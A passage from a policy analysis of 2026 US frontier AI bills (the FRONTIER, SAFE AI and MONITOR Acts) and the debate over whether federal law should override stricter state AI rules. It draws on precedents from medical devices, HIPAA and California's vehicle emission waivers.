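On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline proposed safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, much like the FRONTIER Act.

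The full discussion draft, released in early December, goes much further. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

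The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs might be a limit on compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer comes under the law by passing 10^26, whereas the draft could let a regulator cap the compute used by a developer that was already covered.

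Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, at about the same time. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the models or safeguards | Licensed IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators | IVOs |
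| Government power over a model | Emergency orders | Can block dangerous models | Can block a release; sets safety standards | Approval needed before release |
| Stricter state laws | Overrides them in three areas | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Parties | Both | Democratic | Both | Democratic |

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, and they may have access to classified information about weapons. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more. IVOs could probably grow faster, but they would have the conflicts of interest that the July bill tries to control.

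Congress could also define frontier models without a compute threshold. In July the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published a bill that defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or could be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would include a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It also includes systems that combine several models, so it could cover a capable agent paired with a weaker model with knowledge of pathogens. But a developer couldn't tell from its own records whether it was covered, and "could be modified" might include a great many open-weight models.

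Timing is a problem for the stronger bills too. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If it became law on February 1, 2027, those measures would begin in August 2028. The executive branch is moving faster on at least one point. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

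None of these bills is close to a final vote. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking comments on its text. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

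## Should a national law override stricter state rules?

The July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act would both put federal duties on frontier developers, but only the November version would let states demand more. Many of the usual arguments for "one national framework" are reasons to have a federal law, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would often achieve the same goals as a law that blocks stricter state rules.

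### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a ceiling is that a state rule about training is, in practice, a rule for the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. It can show different notices to users in Ohio and Oregon, but it can't afford to train a separate model for each state when a run on the scale of Grok 4 costs about $500 million. California has about a ninth of the US population. If its legislature told developers to leave a subject out of their training data, a nurse in Texas, who can't vote in California, would get a model that knew little about that subject.

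This argument doesn't depend on the doubtful estimates of what a patchwork of state laws costs. But harm crosses state lines too. If a lab in a state with no safety rules releases a model that helps someone spread a pathogen, people die in states whose voters never agreed to that lack of rules. That is a reason to set a national minimum standard, but not to stop states from setting stricter ones.

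National security is also mainly a federal job. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, testers may have to compare its answers with secrets that state officials aren't allowed to see. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, agrees that the federal government's classified intelligence and secure computers are advantages. But Khan adds that agencies don't yet have the workable clearance and data-sharing arrangements they need to use those resources on AI models.

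Expertise is also scarce. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that Illinois can't run a demanding audit program for out-of-state technology companies. The Illinois law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write them. Since developers pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in little detail. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks, and Bullock wants it to start soon because building a competent regulator takes years.

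These points show that a federal regulator could do the job better, but not that Illinois has to stop doing it. The shortage of experts is a reason to override stricter state rules only if states start competing for them. METR had ten business days to examine Claude Mythos 5.1. If ten states each required a separate evaluation of that length, every new model would need 100 business days of testing, most of it repeated work. States could avoid this by accepting one another's evaluations, but they don't have to.

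The White House also warns that conflicting state laws would weaken "our ability to lead in the global AI race", as quoted in Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Trahan replies that events have debunked this, because California's frontier law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the top AI companies. Her claim is too strong, because eleven months is a short time and the law mostly requires documents that the big developers were already writing. California's experience shows that one light law didn't drive the industry away, but it doesn't prove that a dozen stricter ones wouldn't.

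### The case for letting states go further

Congress might set a weak rule and then fail to update it, and a federal ceiling would prevent states from adding stricter rules. Bullock points out that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a ceiling could lock in a framework written for the models of 2026.

Privacy law gives some reason to worry, because Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one. Alvarez partly blames the technology industry, since companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws often opposed federal privacy bills that would have overridden many of them.

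Congress can override a foolish state rule about training without preempting others, but no state can override a foolish ceiling set by Congress. A supporter of preemption could answer that a Congress too gridlocked to update its own law is also too gridlocked to override a bad state one. That is a fair objection, but courts can still strike down the worst state laws, and a legislature can repair its own, as Colorado's did.

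Some state protections could also disappear with nothing to replace them. The 2025 moratorium is the clearest example. Alvarez lists laws it might have blocked, including Minnesota and Texas bans on political deepfakes shortly before an election, and a Utah law that adds AI-made pictures to the definition of child sexual abuse material. The House version exempted some criminal laws, but the Senate version didn't. Its definition of an AI system was so broad that it could have covered almost any computational tool.

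Even a law that creates federal duties can leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of working federal oversight. Khan warns that Congress can override state law in a day, while the tests and auditors a federal system needs may take years to develop. The July FRONTIER Act would leave such a gap.

### Development for Washington, use for the states?

One popular compromise is to have Congress regulate how companies build models and states regulate how people use them. In its March 2026 framework, the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Goodwin adds that states would keep their general laws against harmful conduct and their zoning power over data centers. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan divided authority in a similar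 way.

The division between use and development works well for many laws. Nevada, for example, bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. That rule concerns use, because the utility has to put a person in charge and the model's developer doesn't have to change anything. A rule about how developers secure unreleased weights clearly concerns development.

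A state law requiring image models to refuse to make sexual images of children is much harder to classify, because it is meant to prevent a terrible use but also dictates how a model behaves. A developer could comply by removing certain pictures from the training data or training the model to decline such requests, both of which change the model. Or it could add a filter that checks each request and finished picture, which changes only the product.

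How a company can comply with a state law depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can rely on a filter, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The same state law could therefore count as a rule about use when a company hosts its model and a rule about development when it publishes the weights.

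Under general criminal law, a state could still prosecute a person who makes or keeps such images, whatever software they used. But that person may be anonymous or live abroad, and a law against possession doesn't require the developer to prevent anything. Just Security argues more broadly that nearly 100 measures in 38 states reflect legislators' judgment that existing law isn't enough for AI. Legislators can be wrong about that, but existing law does leave a gap for these images.

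Colorado's new law on automated decisions looks safely on the states' side of the line because it applies to uses such as hiring and lending. Yet Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have overridden it. The likely reason is that the law also regulates developers, who must give employers information about their systems.

### How the wording decides the result

Whether the state law on sexual images of children survives depends on a few words in the federal statute.

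| What the federal clause bars | Does the state's refusal rule survive? |
|---|---|
| State laws "relating to" AI | No |
| State laws "regulating" AI models, as in the 2025 moratorium | No, unless an exemption for criminal laws covers it |
| State laws that "expressly regulate" development | Probably, if the text mentions only images supplied to users |
| State laws "specifically regulating" development, as in the June 2026 draft | Probably not, if a developer can comply only by changing the model |
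| New duties in three areas of catastrophic risk, as in the July 2026 bill | Yes |

The difference between "expressly" and "specifically" could matter a great deal. Congress used "expressly regulates" in its 2003 law on spam email. Under that phrase, Bullock explains, a court looks at the text of the state law. A state could avoid preemption with a law that forbids companies to supply the images but never mentions training.

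No existing preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock can only predict how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, citing *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. (California won the later pork case, *Ross*, where the producers didn't rely on a preemption clause.) By the same reasoning, a ban on supplying a model that can make these images is a command to train it differently if there is no other way to comply.

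Bullock believes the June draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might also have overridden laws such as Idaho's on chatbots and children, if companies could realistically comply only through how they train their models. The sponsors surely didn't want this. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, praised the draft for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children".

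The July bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much clearer on this point. Its exception for laws that protect minors extends to rules on sexually explicit content. Unlike the exception for laws on use, it applies even if a law puts duties on developers, so a state could require refusals even from a company that publishes its weights.

A federal law that doesn't mention state law is also risky, because courts can infer that it preempts state rules. Jung thinks this could happen under a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, which would have a federal office help agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. Preemption seems unlikely while the practices stay voluntary, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence to the bill.

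### Four ways to divide the power

Suppose Congress requires large developers to publish a safety framework and does nothing else. One state already requires a more detailed framework, a yearly audit, and crisis messages in companion chatbots.

| Federal design | State framework rule | State audit rule | State chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on all AI regulation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
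| Floor | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Ceiling with a three-year sunset | Suspended for three years | Suspended for three years | Suspended for three years |
| Displacement only where a federal duty exists | Falls | Depends on the wording | Stands |

A sunset, a date on which a provision expires, should limit the damage from a bad ceiling and give Congress a reason to return to the subject. Houchin said the June draft "ensures Congress remains engaged" as the technology changes. Bullock saw less value in it because the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 may matter more than the ones they have now. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, their long-run rate, they would use 125 times as much compute after three years.

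Congress can also extend a temporary limit on state law. Supporters of AI preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access for three years. Alvarez considers it a better model than the AI moratorium because it covered one well-defined activity and had an end date. But Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Before accepting a three-year ceiling on AI rules, a state would have to consider that Congress might extend it too.

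Overriding state rules only where a federal duty exists looks like the fairest compromise, since people never lose a state protection without getting a federal one. Workplace safety law partly works this way, because a state can regulate a hazard on its own if no federal standard covers it. The difficulty is deciding whether a state rule and a federal duty cover the same subject. The audit rule in the table would survive if the federal subject is "publishing a framework", but not if it is "frontier safety". Khan raises this problem with OpenAI's proposal, which would override state rules on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that could take courts years to interpret.

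A federal law can also cover the same subject as the state rules it preempts but apply to different companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the July bill as matching preemption to the functions the bill covers. Yet the software firm in the earlier example would lose its California framework duty and get no federal one. To replace each state duty with a federal one, Congress would have to limit preemption to developers that have the federal duty.

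### What happened with medical devices, health records and cars

Congress chose a ceiling for medical devices. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths. Manufacturers didn't yet need federal approval to sell most devices, but California had begun to require its own. In 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over devices and barred states from setting safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

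Federal preemption of state device rules spared manufacturers from seeking 50 approvals for one pacemaker, but it also limited patients' ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a man injured when a catheter burst could not use state law to challenge a design the FDA had approved after a full review. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker part that went through a quicker process, in which the FDA mainly checked that it resembled a device already on sale. The full review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for the quicker one.

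The strongest federal protection thus went to the products that federal officials had examined most closely. The precedent therefore fits the July FRONTIER Act poorly, because that bill would not require any federal agency to approve a model before release. It would fit better if Congress adopted something like the SAFE AI Act, with government evaluators and binding standards. Even then, a single approval would go out of date faster than one for a catheter, because developers keep changing their models after release.

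The federal privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which most hospitals and insurers have had to follow since 2003, set a minimum standard and leave stricter state privacy laws in place. For example, they normally give a hospital 30 days to provide a patient with copies of medical records, while California allows 15. A California hospital can comply with both by providing the copies within 15 days.

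HIPAA's floor gave patients in every state some basic rights and left states free to deal with things Congress hadn't foreseen. In 2023, for example, Washington State passed a law on health data held by apps and websites, much of which HIPAA doesn't cover. But hospital networks and researchers working in several states have to compare each state's law with the federal rules, provision by provision.

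A federal minimum that states could exceed would suit the duties in the state frontier laws, such as publishing documents and reporting incidents, because a company can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. It would work less well for rules about training. If one state required a model to discuss a subject and another required the developer to train it not to, the same model could not comply with both.

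In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which had severe smog and already had standards. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency for each new set of rules, and the agency may refuse only on limited grounds. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards. Alvarez offers the Clean Air Act as a model in which states can go beyond a federal baseline, but under the act only California can write its own stricter standards for new cars.

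Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and California has been able to try stricter ones first. More than a dozen states have adopted its programs for cleaner cars and trucks. But an exception that depends on federal permission can be revoked. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking the waivers for several of California's most ambitious vehicle rules, and California sued.

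Something similar could work for frontier AI. Congress could write a national standard and allow one stricter alternative, which other states could copy word for word. Developers would prepare at most two sets of documents, and the country would still have somewhere to test tougher rules. This would do less for the nurse in Texas, because a developer would probably train one model to the stricter standard and sell it everywhere. Carmakers, by contrast, used to sell some models in separate California versions.

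### Who wants what

The White House wants a ceiling on the regulation of AI development, with few new federal burdens. But its framework does recommend federal privacy protections and age checks for AI services that children are likely to use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI accepts more regulation in return for uniform rules. Under what it calls "reverse federalism", Congress would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law, then override state rules on the risks it covers. OpenAI would also require federal testing before release, although the testers could not block a model. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect yet, so Congress would be copying rules before the states have tried them for long.

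Anthropic wants less preemption than OpenAI does. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed overriding state law only for functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing covered models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and only if the federal law is strong. Courts would resolve doubts in favor of the states. Obeying the federal rules would not protect developers, including Anthropic, from lawsuits under state law, so someone in Riegel's position could still sue.

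The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for dividing regulation between development and use, with Congress governing the national market for AI models and states punishing harmful uses within their borders. The firm owns stakes in many start-ups, which have fewer lawyers than OpenAI to track state laws, and it would also profit if those start-ups faced lighter rules. It helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the industry. Hashim reports that on election night in November the committee lost the only competitive race it had entered.

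Some state attorneys general want federal AI rules that leave states free to set stricter ones. In September, 26 attorneys general, including those of American Samoa and the District of Columbia, urged Congress to regulate AI immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They want federal oversight of safety testing, a ban on preempting state law, and full authority to enforce the federal protections themselves. The group calls itself bipartisan, but most of its members are Democrats, and all of them would keep or gain power under the proposal.

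Members of Congress disagree about preemption within both parties. Houchin wants a single standard, while her fellow Republican Chip Roy rejects preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the 2025 moratorium and then turned against it, saying that Congress first had to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy. Alvarez cautions that the 99–1 vote wasn't a vote against preemption in principle, since the moratorium also failed because of its drafting and the rules for budget bills. According to Jung, Democrat Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, has denounced all attempts to preempt the states. Her fellow Democrat Trahan was willing to accept some preemption in July.

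Bullock calls it "a very reasonable compromise" to trade state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports for strong federal versions of the same duties. The June draft would have overridden much more state law than that, so Bullock opposed it as written despite praising its federal rules. But Bullock also criticizes people who reject any deal, arguing that without a statute, the executive branch will keep making decisions like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, with powers that Congress never designed for AI.

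The terms of such a bargain have changed since the summer, when Republicans controlled Congress and their support depended on overriding state laws. The day after the midterms, Hashim wrote that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Democrats would still need the signature of President Trump, who wants a single federal standard.
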